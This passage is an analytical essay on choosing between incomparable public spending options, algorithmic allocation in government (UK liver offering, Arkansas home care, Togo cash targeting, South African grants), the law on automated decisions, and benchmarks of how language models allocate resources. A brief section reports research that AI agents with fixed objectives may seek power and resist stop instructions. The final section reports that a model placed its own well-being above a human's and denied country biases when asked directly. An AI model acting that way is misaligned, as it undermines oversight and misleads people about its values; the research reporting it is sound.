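Some philosophers think that even a single well-informed person can face options she can't rank. Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly and see whether it becomes the better one. Suppose an official can't choose between funding a life-extending drug and giving cash to poor households, and then the payment to each household rises by £10. If the two options had been equally good, the extra £10 would have made the cash better, so if she still can't choose, they weren't equally good.

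Philosophers disagree about how the options compare in such cases. Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks it is often vague which is better, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, so it makes sense to compare composers with scientists, but it would be absurd to say that Bach and Einstein were exactly equal.

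A system's designers need to distinguish these cases from ignorance. If officials don't know how well a drug works, they can pay for another trial, but that would waste money if they already know everything about the drug and the cash and still can't rank them. If the boundary is vague, someone with authority could draw a line, as governments do when they set the voting age.

Designers also shouldn't record "can't compare" as "equal". Parfit imagined someone for whom being a writer would be no better than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer. A system that treated both comparisons with the doctor as ties would conclude that the two writing careers were equally good, even though the more successful one is better. Eckersley complains that existing systems make this sort of mistake when a person reports being torn, by treating the report as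 indifference or as no information.

In the £30 million case, the values of health, income and culture might conflict in this way even though nobody is born. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, thinks such conflicts are a more likely source of imprecision than differences in population size. But he also thinks the imprecision should end at some point. Broome calls incomparability that spreads too far "greedy". An official who can't compare 500 courses of a drug with 10,000 cash payments should be able to compare the same 500 courses with 10 million payments. If she can, she has at least a rough range of weights that a system can use.

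### Picking an unbeaten option or drawing lots

Suppose the authority accepts that γ, the degree of priority for the worst-off, could be anything from 0 to 2. Both the drug and the cash beat the concerts at every value in that range. The drug beats the cash at some values and loses to it at others, so both are unbeaten.

The result depends heavily on the range of values used. A wider range offends fewer people but rules out fewer options. The concerts ranked first in pounds when a QALY was worth £35,000 and incomes were unweighted, so a range that included those values would leave them unbeaten as well.

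The simplest rule lets the system pick either unbeaten option. This is quick and needs no official, but the software must have some way to break the tie. If the code takes the first option listed, and the drug is always listed first, patients will receive the money every year and the authority will have a complete ranking that nobody approved.

Careless picking can also lead to a result that everyone agrees is worse. Suppose the system turns down a drug for 550 patients in favour of the cash, and a week later swaps the cash for the same drug for 500 patients. Neither option is better than the other in either choice, but together the choices leave 50 fewer patients treated. The designers can prevent this by ruling out any option that is worse than one the system has already turned down. The system then has to keep a record of past offers, and two authorities with identical options might have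 to decide differently because they turned down different offers in the past.

A lottery avoids hidden favouritism by giving the patients and the households an equal chance. Over hundreds of small grants, each group would win about half the time, but in a single £30 million decision, one group gets everything. The patients are about 75, so the promise of another draw in a few years may be worth little to them. The authority would also have to tell the losers that a random number had decided the outcome, which many people would find insulting when lives are at stake.

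Eckersley suggests a refinement for systems that use probabilities. The system chooses at random from only the options that are sufficiently likely to be best, and gives the likelier ones a better chance. This excludes the worst options, but the system sometimes picks a programme that it rates as probably inferior.

### Asking a person unless one option leads

Another of Eckersley's rules combines automatic decisions with referrals. The system acts on the option most likely to be best if

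p(first) − p(second) ≥ δ,

where δ (delta) is a margin that the authority sets. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the authority considers every γ from 0 to 2 equally likely. The cash is the better programme when γ is above about 0.78, so it has a 61% chance of being better, against 39% for the drug. With that lead of 22 percentage points, the system would pay the households if the required margin were 20 points, but refer the decision if it were 25. If the authority considered only values from 0 to 1, the drug would lead by 78% to 22% and the system would buy it under either margin. Choosing the probabilities can therefore decide the result just as choosing γ would, even though they look like a neutral measure of doubt. Comparing the probabilities also ignores the stakes, because a 39% chance of a small mistake counts the same as a 39% chance of a terrible one.

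People go without help while officials consider a referral. If ten of the 500 patients died each month during a three-month delay, 30 people would each lose the two QALYs that the drug would have given them. That is a total of 60 QALYs, or £4.2 million at £70,000 per QALY.

For decisions about individual cases, the main burden is the number of referrals. Suppose a housing system handles 50,000 applications a year and 8% fall inside the margin. Officials would receive 4,000 referrals. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 2,000 hours, more than one person works in a year. If a wider margin caught 30%, the authority would need four or five full-time staff, and without them officials could end up reviewing cases only as a formality.

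A referral also helps only if the person has something to add. A doctor who knows that a patient has stopped taking her tablets has information that the system lacks. But an official who can't rank health against income any better than the formula can will still have to choose one, and another official might choose the other. Her decision may still be worth having because she is accountable for it, but the authority shouldn't treat it as evidence that the option she chose is better.

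Another argument for referrals doesn't depend on population ethics. Benavoli and his co-authors analyse a game in which a system can act at once, defer to a person or do nothing. They prove that if the person reasons imperfectly, as everyone does, the system will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than using a single best guess. Eckersley makes a broader, unproven conjecture that powerful agents with an open-ended objective and no uncertainty about it would almost always try to take power away from others.

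Uncertainty alone may not keep a referral binding. If the system weighs an instruction to stop against other considerations, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and avoiding the £4.2 million cost of delay might be enough. Benavoli and colleagues propose that such an instruction should take absolute priority over the task, as leximin puts the worst-off person first. Absolute priority is hard to defend as a rule for dividing money but much easier to defend for an order to stop, because the official can always tell the system to start again.

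### Reporting where the ranking changes

A system can also leave the decision to the authority and report what the decision depends on. In the £30 million case, it could report that the cash is the better choice if γ is above about 0.8, and the drug if γ is below that. Officials who disagree about the exact value of γ may still agree on the choice. If one favours 1 and another favours 2, both would choose the cash.

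This works best when only one number is in doubt. When two are in doubt, the switch point becomes a line. For example, the drug is better than the cash if a QALY is worth more than about £67,000 when η is 1, or more than about £85,000 when η is 1.3. Officials can still read that from a graph. If the drug's effect and the value of the concerns were also in doubt, few officials would be able to follow the result. Somebody would then have to decide which numbers matter most, and the system would have to show only those.

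Officials might also pick their favourite programme first and then announce a weight that supports it. The authority can make this harder by asking them to publish a range of acceptable weights before anyone calculates the results. If the weight at which the preferred programme changes falls outside that range, every acceptable weight favours the same programme. Otherwise, officials have to make the choice publicly.

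This causes less delay than sending officials an unexplained request for a decision, because they know what they have to settle. It suits the few large budget choices an authority makes each year, but it is no use for 50,000 housing applications. For those, officials would have to agree on the weights beforehand and have the system refer only the unusual cases to them.

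## Distributive rules inside government systems and what the law allows

Officials who have no time to consider every application can agree on a rule in advance and let software apply it. Governments already do this to allocate transplants, home care and cash grants. When a coding mistake or bad data makes the software apply the rule wrongly, hardly anyone defends the result. But sometimes the people who lose out think the rule itself is unfair, even though the software applied it correctly.

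### How Britain offers livers

The UK's liver transplant list had 781 people on it on 31 March 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. About half of donated livers come from people who die of a brain injury, and since March 2018 an algorithm has ranked most of the adults who could receive one of these livers. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to estimated need.

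The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals the NHS considered for the new scheme. The scheme could give priority to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most extra days of life from one. These are the three rules Das distinguishes. The NHS chose to rank patients by the extra days they would gain.

Specialists made that choice. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group began looking in 2013 for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit. In a simulation described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, this method reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life. The group's instructions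 had largely determined the answer, because they didn't mention quality of life or how long patients had already lived.

The score for each patient is

score = expected days alive over five years with this liver − expected days alive over five years without a transplant.

According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and the surgeon decides whether to accept it.

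Some people need a transplant even though they are not likely to die soon, for example because constant itching stops them from sleeping. The scheme sends about one liver in ten, picked at random, to a separate list for these patients, who are ranked by waiting time rather than by a score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Seventy-Eight Month Review* counts 444 such livers out of 4,385. With the lottery, nobody has to decide how many days of life are worth as much as relief from itching, although somebody still had to choose what proportion of livers to set aside.

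### Why younger patients score lower

Researchers ran the formula on the records of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit, adding synthetic data where needed. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill on the standard British measure of liver disease. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely without being ill enough to join the list, while many younger patients had to become critically ill first.

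The gap comes almost entirely from how long patients were predicted to live without a transplant. The formula predicted that older patients would live 263 days without one and younger patients 861, but that both groups would live about 1,600 days with one, close to the five-year maximum of 1,825. So a rule that is supposed to combine need with survival after a transplant mostly prioritises patients by how soon they would die without one.

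The formula puts younger patients at a disadvantage because it does not count anything after five years. In the example below, the first row is close to the Edinburgh medians and the second is invented.

| | Patient aged 35 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Years left with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Whole gain | 27.6 | 11.3 |
| Gain counted over five years | 2.6 | 4.3 |

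The younger patient gains more than twice as much life but comes second. With a ten-year limit she would still come second, by 7.6 years to 9.3, and she would come first only if the limit were longer than about 13.7 years. (Real forecasts allow for some older patients dying early, which would bring the switch forward.)

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, explains that the scheme began with a five-year limit because longer-term data weren't available. Although the reason was technical, the limit works like an ethical rule that gives no value to survival beyond five years. The groups asked for the score to give later years more weight and to include quality of life. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, described the wait as existing rather than living.

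Part of the gap may also be a forecasting error. The models were trained on data from past waiting lists. If the sickest young patients left those lists quickly because they got transplants, young people would look safer than they are. Better data could correct that error, but couldn't show whether a patient of 65 should have priority over one of 35, the subject of the fair innings argument.

AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist, who told the Financial Times that patients under 45 can't score high enough for priority, however ill they are. They can still get a liver from a donor who died because the heart stopped, since the local centre picks the recipient in those cases. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls these livers a lifeline for some patients whom the algorithm disadvantages.

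The scheme also has results in its favour. Death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups, and in the best years fewer people died waiting. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant found that the yearly figure afterwards ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic closed several centres for a time, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the algorithm.

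Managers have changed the software several times. In September 2019 an untested change, plainly an error, altered which patients appeared in the ranking, and managers removed it after eight days. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, they set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero, although it was statistically significant. That decision was closer to a judgement about what should count.

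A formal review in 2025 went further. According to PSC Support, the draft recommended a score that gives more weight to need, includes quality of life and doesn't use age without adjustment. It also recommended a right of appeal and a tool for calculating scores. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that work to implement it would follow. That may take time, because some changes the scheme's advisers had agreed were still not in the software more than five years later.

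### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home help a disabled person should get under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced a formula. An assessor asked each client more than 250 questions, and software used about 60 of the answers to place the client in a "resource utilization group", a category of people who tend to need similar amounts of care. Each group came with a fixed number of hours.

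Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report in a critical commentary on automated government that people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost between 20% and 50% of their care. One of them, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. Other clients gained hours because the formula treated similar answers alike, whereas nurses had varied in their generosity.

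Lecher also reported that the software used a version of the calculation that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and that it coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. Fixing the code would have helped them, but it wouldn't have shown how many hours each group should receive. Statistics can show which clients resemble each other, but how much help a group gets also depends on what the state is willing to pay.

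In *Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the formula because the department had not given the public proper notice that it was replacing the nurses' discretion. The judges did not rule that 32 hours was too few. The state later adopted another method, which adds up the minutes needed for each task, such as bathing or preparing meals.

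In Idaho, a formula set a yearly care budget for each disabled adult in a Medicaid programme. In 2016, a federal judge found the formula too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. The ruling concerned the quality of the calculation, so better notice to participants would not have made the formula lawful.

### Finding poor people in Togo

When the pandemic began, Togo had no register showing which households were poor. Its government wanted to send emergency cash to rural areas quickly, with money from the charity GiveDirectly. Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues describe the method for choosing recipients in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

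The team used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons, which are small districts. It then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living conditions and trained a model to predict their daily spending from their phone records, such as how often they made calls. The model estimated the spending of other subscribers in those cantons, and those estimated to spend less than $1.25 a day could receive payments.

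The model wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the government's options for choosing people by location. It left out 9% to 35% more than methods using a complete national register would have, but no such register existed, so location was the fairer comparison.

The forecasting errors are easy to recognise. For example, a poor trader who makes many business calls may look rich. The design excluded other people. Someone without a phone left no records for the model to use, and someone equally poor in the 101st canton lived outside the area covered. The $1.25 line reflected the budget as well as a view of poverty, since a higher line would have required smaller payments or more money.

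A targeting system can also change what officials mean by poverty. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* (2026) describes research by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi on Peru's household targeting system. They argue that turning people's lives into data can alter how a government defines a social problem and decides who deserves help. If Togo's model became permanent, a family could be officially poor because of its phone use, even if a visitor to its home would see otherwise.

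### Automated vetting in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 a month, about $23. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the authorities checked their incomes automatically against bank accounts and government databases.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). The government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million people, so fewer than a third were receiving the money.

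The bank check treated any deposit as income, so a temporary loan or money received on behalf of someone else could disqualify an applicant. These applicants were poor under the government's own definition, so refusing them was an error in applying the rule. They could appeal only online, which was little use to people who had trouble getting online.

Some people lost the grant for reasons other than error. The same regulations set the income limit at R350 a month, and ministers raised it to R624 later that year. Someone with R500 a month would have been ineligible until the limit rose, even if the software worked perfectly. The stricter limit therefore probably explains some of the fall in recipients, which Gaffley attributes to the digital process.

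The vetting also affected the national budget. Refusing the R370 monthly grant to a million people saves R4.4 billion a year, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rands as the number of recipients fell. A loose definition of income can therefore shift money away from the poor without any minister proposing a cut. Officials may later take the lower spending as evidence of lower need.

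The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court held that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The court also ordered ministers to plan for increases in the grant and its income limit. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late August 2026.

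### Current plans, and budgets

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that chooses which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still decide whether to change a payment. The department says such reviews have saved £1.7 billion. However, the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of them identify a payment error, which means nearly four people with correct claims are reviewed for every error found.

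That figure describes the review programme, not the new model, which might select claims better. But someone still has to decide how many correct claims are worth disturbing to find one mistake. The department keeps some of the selection criteria secret to stop fraudsters from avoiding them. This is sensible, but it makes it hard for claimants to find out whether the model is selecting too many disabled people, as researchers say some of the department's earlier tools did.

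In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan, to run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh quote a description of AI as an "executive partner" that acts in real time, and say it is meant to do so without human intervention. They call the plan reckless. Its effect on distribution would depend on which services the agents run. Renewing a driving licence takes money from nobody, but an agent that stops a pension makes a binding decision in an individual case.

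No government is known to have let an AI system make a budget choice. In 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and put it in charge of public tenders, but officials use a tender to choose a supplier after someone has decided what to buy. The United Arab Emirates plans to run services on AI agents, which doesn't by itself mean the agents will decide how to divide money between hospitals and housing.

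Governments have, however, used much simpler formulas to set default levels of spending. Under Britain's "triple lock", the state pension rises each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. In most years this moves money towards pensioners without a new debate about who needs it most. Ministers can suspend the rule, as they did with the earnings part in 2022, but they then have to defend the change in public.

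### The law on automated case choices

European data protection law applies mainly to decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception covers decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a parliament can often permit automated benefit decisions.

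A decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office could not avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every score.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new law generally permits significant automated decisions, but people must be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so the protection depends heavily on what comes to count as meaningful.

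British benefits law has long been more permissive. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation. The department's promise that staff will decide the reviewed Universal Credit claims is therefore mainly a policy, which a later minister could change.

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services as high-risk. These systems need risk management, good data, records and human oversight, and public bodies must assess their effects on fundamental rights before using them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that lawmakers had postponed them to 2 December 2027.

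Even then, the Act may not cover the simplest systems, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. An automated check of bank balances that refuses benefits to anyone with deposits above a fixed sum might fall outside the definition, although it can harm as many people as a trained model. The Act also lets governments decide how generous a benefit is, so a well-documented system could correctly apply a rule that gives poor families very little.

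None of this would settle the £30 million case. Choosing the drug over the cash payments is not a decision about an identifiable person, so Article 22 wouldn't apply. It could apply afterwards, when a system decided which 10,000 households should receive £3,000 each.

### Whether human reviewers correct the system

Many of these safeguards depend on a person noticing and rejecting a bad recommendation. In Poland's job centres, for example, software began sorting unemployed people into three groups in 2014, and each person's group determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues, in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), linked this to lack of time and fear of criticism from superiors.

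A low rate of changes doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since the software might usually be right. Better evidence comes from cases where researchers know a recommendation was wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found one in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault.

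The call staff had information of their own, including what the caller had said and the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it would be much less likely to spot a mistake. The study also covered only one office, with trained staff, so it doesn't show that a hurried clerk in a benefits office would do as well.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no general tendency to trust the algorithm more. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, but a later experiment with civil servants didn't repeat that result. The civil servants took part after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made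 them more careful.

Reviewers may also change a recommendation because they disagree with the rule. Virginia introduced risk scores to help judges send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that the scores affected sentences but did not reduce imprisonment overall. Judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as risky. Youth makes reoffending more likely, but many judges also think it makes a person less to blame. When they departed from the score, they were pursuing a different aim rather than correcting a statistical error.

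In a distributive system, that kind of review can give similar people different amounts, which Arkansas had hoped to avoid. One official might restore a disabled client's care hours out of sympathy while another refuses. If officials repeatedly override a formula for the same reason, they have probably found a fault in the rule, and changing it for everyone would be fairer than making clients depend on getting a sympathetic reviewer.

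Reviewers also see only the cases that reach them. A benefits officer can clear a claimant the model wrongly flagged, but she never sees the incorrect claims it missed. A surgeon can refuse a liver for the patient at the top of the list, but refusing it doesn't show him whether a younger patient further down should have ranked first.

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people often can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring their approval can make a bad system look legitimate. He wanted agencies to show, before using a system, that it was suitable and that the proposed oversight worked. Requiring this evidence seems better than just requiring an official to be present, because an agency could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the cases and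 counting how many they caught.

### The law on rules and budgets

Courts can review the rule behind a decision in an individual case, often by examining how the government made that rule. The *Ledgerwood* judgment required Arkansas to consult the public before changing how it set care hours. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that important parts of the job centres' system for sorting unemployed people should have been in an act of parliament instead of a minister's regulation, and the government abandoned the system. In both cases, elected or accountable bodies could have adopted much the same formula by following the proper procedure.

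South Africa's constitution goes further by giving people a right to social assistance, which the state must realise gradually within its available resources. The High Court could therefore examine who was losing the grant as well as how officials had made the regulations. It came close to making a budget decision when it told ministers to plan for a larger grant, but it left them to decide the size of the increase and how to fund it. The appeal may overturn that order.

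In the United States, Congress sets the federal budget. The Constitution allows the Treasury to spend money only under appropriations made by law, so an AI system could draft a budget but couldn't enact one. Congress can give an agency discretion over how to use the money it appropriates. Since *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide that discretion.

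This test is easy to pass. 1935 is the only year in which the court has struck down statutes for giving agencies too much legislative power, and it has accepted instructions as loose as to regulate in the public interest. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld by six votes to three a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, although a private company helps to calculate how much telecoms firms must pay into it. The majority accepted this because the company advises the commission, which keeps the power to decide.

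No Supreme Court case concerns delegation to an AI system, but the judgment suggests how a court might treat it. If Congress gave an agency $30 million for "health or the relief of poverty", and the agency used a system's recommendation while remaining free to reject it, the arrangement would resemble the one the court approved. A statute that gave the system the final decision would be much more open to challenge. The agency would also have to give reasons for its choice that a court could review, so reporting that the system gave that option the highest score would probably not be enough.

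## How language models divide resources when asked

Somebody chose how much each factor counts in a transplant score, and a patient group can find out who. Officials can also ask a large language model about scarce resources, but nobody wrote down how much each factor should count in its answers, so researchers have to infer this from the answers themselves. They have tried this with simulated jobs, pirate treasure and choices between human lives. A model's answers to one kind of question are a poor guide to its answers to another.

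### A town with 12 workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told each of 20 models that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign factual questions and mathematics problems to 12 members, who were smaller language models. A member earned a commission for each task, even if its answer was wrong, and the mayor could then give a failed task to another member. After every attempt, the mayor saw each member's record and running measures of the town's inequality and efficiency.

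The benchmark has 63 cases of 50 tasks each. The researchers grouped tasks on which the same members did well, so a mayor who wanted correct answers always had a reason to keep choosing the strongest members.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every member has received the same number of tasks and close to 1 if one member has received them all. Their measure of efficiency was return on investment (ROI), the reward for correct answers divided by the cost of computing all the answers. The final score is

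score = (1 − Gini) × ROI.

If five of the 12 members shared all the tasks equally and the other seven got none, 1 − Gini would be 5/12, or about 0.42. OpenAI's GPT-5-High scored almost exactly that. The table compares three of the models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | ROI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
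| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Member with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the members with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Only five of the 20 models beat random choice. None beat either the rule that gave each task to the member with the fewest tasks or the rule that ignored fairness. Skill at conversation did not help, since GPT-5-High was near the top of a popular ranking of chat models and still beat neither rule.

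### Why "utilitarian" is a poor description

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, because they put the group's productivity ahead of equality. But utilitarians add up well-being, and members of this town benefit from commissions, one of which is paid to somebody for each attempt at a task. If every commission does its recipient the same amount of good, a utilitarian has no reason to care who gets it. If a member's tenth commission does less good than the first, a utilitarian would spread the work evenly. A utilitarian might still favour the strongest members if correct answers helped other people, but the benchmark doesn't include any such people.

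The models weren't very efficient at producing correct answers, either. The highest ROI any of them achieved was 69, compared with 122 for the rule that ignored fairness. GPT-5-High divided tasks far less equally than the rule that always chose the member with the fewest tasks, but its ROI was only slightly higher (44 versus 39). One reason may be that it relied on members' reputations. The prompt included each member's results on standard tests, and the correlation between those results and the number of tasks received was 0.80 for GPT-5-High, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the inequality therefore seems to come from relying too heavily on those results.

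No person gained or lost anything in the experiment, and the prompt contained evidence of this. It called the recipients members of a town, but it also listed their scores on tests of AI systems and described one test as measuring a model's ability to follow formatting instructions. Sending jobs to the best software is ordinary engineering, so a model that does it may behave differently when the recipients are unemployed people.

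The score also contains a trade-off. It multiplies fairness by ROI, so doubling one makes up for halving the other. A different formula would produce a different ranking. If the researchers had squared the fairness figure to give it more weight, then on their published averages Kimi-K2 would replace DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, random choice would beat all 20 models, and the rule that ignored fairness would fall from above every model to near the bottom. Choosing the exponent is like choosing γ, the degree of priority for the worst-off, and the models' behaviour can't show which value is right.

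Models' answers to medical questions, however, are hard to reconcile with a general utilitarian tendency. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) presented 11 models with conflicts between four principles of medical ethics. Justice had the highest win rate in every model, between 57% and 70%, and the models mostly interpreted it as equal shares. Equal division also differs from giving priority to the worst-off, because it ignores the fact that some patients are much sicker than others.

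### Shorter answers and threats

Shi and colleagues also told nine of the models to explain their choices either briefly or in one short sentence. They report that models became more utilitarian when they "thought less", with fairness falling and efficiency rising. The detailed results only partly support this. With one-sentence explanations, eight of the nine models divided the work less equally, but ROI rose in only five. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its ROI from 69 to 47. A limit on the length of answers, which an authority might introduce to save money, can therefore change who gets the work.

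In another test, the researchers added a sentence or two of social pressure to the prompt. One version included a threat to dismiss the mayor for being unfair, and another included a promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. Averaged across the ten models tested, both versions raised the fairness figure by 0.08, while ROI fell by about 6 points with the threat and 7 with the promise. Two gentler versions, with appeals to justice or to the team's shared values, raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

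Shi and colleagues infer that models, like people, respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both began with the order "You must be fair", and the gentler versions contained no order, so the models may simply have followed the order. Testing this would require a version with the order but no consequence. Either way, one added sentence had a large effect on some models. With the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70.

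### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?*, by Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), compares models with people who answered the same questions. In a typical question, the participant is one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. The participant values the ten items at $236, receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73, and is asked whether this share is acceptable. The share is "proportional" because it is worth at least an equal fraction of the total, which is $59 for each of four pirates. It would also be "envy-free" if the participant valued no other pirate's bundle more.

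The human answers came from an earlier study of 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who each judged ten divisions. Han and colleagues asked every model each person's ten questions in the same order, which produced 1,500 answers per model. The models matched that person's answer between 55% and 67% of the time. The small model Phi-4-14B had the highest match rate, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, matched 61% of the time. Agreement was highest when the share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with each other.

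Most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did, but accepted divisions that met only weaker fairness standards less often. They also made more than 80% of the available exchanges that benefited both sides, while people made fewer than half. Some people gave up a better bundle to help another pirate, but most models never did.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Some participants had to say whether their share was acceptable, while others had to choose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate. Han and colleagues assumed that participants who kept their share judged it fair.

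| Shares judged fair | People | Phi-4-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is your share acceptable?" | 73% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
| "Keep it or swap?" | 31% | 26% | 46% | 26% |

People and Phi-4-14B became much less satisfied when they had to think about swapping, while DeepSeek-R1 became more satisfied. A possible explanation comes from the written reasoning of three models. They usually checked for proportionality or envy when asked about acceptability, but when asked about swapping they mainly considered what they would gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

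These results matter most for a model that negotiates on someone's behalf. Ten indivisible items often can't be split so that nobody envies anyone, and a negotiator that insisted on an envy-free split could reject a deal its client would have taken. The results matter less for a model working for a public authority, which would divide resources among other people rather than judge its own share. Han and colleagues also left out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are central to the choice between funding a drug and giving cash to poor households.

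### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover a model's whole scale of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², such that

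probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is one unit higher for x and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better than small ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle in which the model chose x over y, y over z and z over x.

To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted the curve

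U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

for each country. They could then calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The method also put GPT-4o's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

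The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small differences. Suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them. One life in that country then equals ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If a were 0.5 for both, the same gap in b would make one life equal to about 100. When a is low, the model's choices hardly depend on how many people are saved. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries combined with indifference to numbers, and it needn't mean that the model would let 100 people die to save one.

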